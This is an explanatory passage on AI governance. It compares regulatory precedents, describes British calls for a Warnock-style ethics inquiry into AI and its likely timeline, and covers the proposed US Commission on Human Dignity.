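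The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, looked to other precedents. In its report *New rules?*, Davies and Smakman (2024) drew lessons for AI from British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They concluded that AI needs independent regulators with money and legal powers, and that voluntary schemes are no substitute. They also warned against telling a safety regulator to promote growth, because evidence from other sectors suggested that this can weaken safety without much public benefit. These precedents fit AI better in one respect, since drug companies and banks, like AI companies, are large, secretive and international. But none of the three fields had to begin with a public argument about what should be allowed at all.

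Baroness Harding of Winscombe (a Conservative peer, not the author of *AI Needs You*) wanted that argument when she called for a Warnock-style inquiry in January 2026. She complained that the AI Security Institute asks what models do and not what they should do, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a transcript of the debate. Another peer made a similar point on 26 January, after a minister said that the government does not speculate about future legislation (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026)).

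Warnock's team did not settle public opinion at first, although Harding told the Lords that it had. MPs backed a ban on embryo research seven months after the report, and the law took another five years. An AI inquiry that began in 2027 and kept to Warnock's timetable would produce a statute in 2035. AI can change a lot in that time. Eight years ago, the best language models struggled to keep a long passage on topic. A faster inquiry is possible, but much of what made the British settlement last happened during the delay, when scientists ran a voluntary authority and showed MPs their laboratories.

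No government has appointed such an inquiry for AI as a whole. Britain has an expert commission on AI regulation, but it covers only health care. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argued in September that somebody must keep real authority over decisions in the health service because "accountability cannot be automated".

In the United States the nearest equivalent is a bill by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat and Baptist pastor who is not related to Mary Warnock. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026), a one-page summary from July, says that the government has no institution dedicated to the deeper ethical questions about AI. The bill would create a Commission on Human Dignity, with members from across the political spectrum, to hold hearings, publish reports and advise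 Congress. The commission would focus particularly on bioethics and would have no power to regulate (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*). Experts told News From The States that the commission could help with moral questions but that the proposal falls short in some areas.

A body that only advises is easy to ignore. The health department, for example, never acted on the Ethics Advisory Board's 1979 report.
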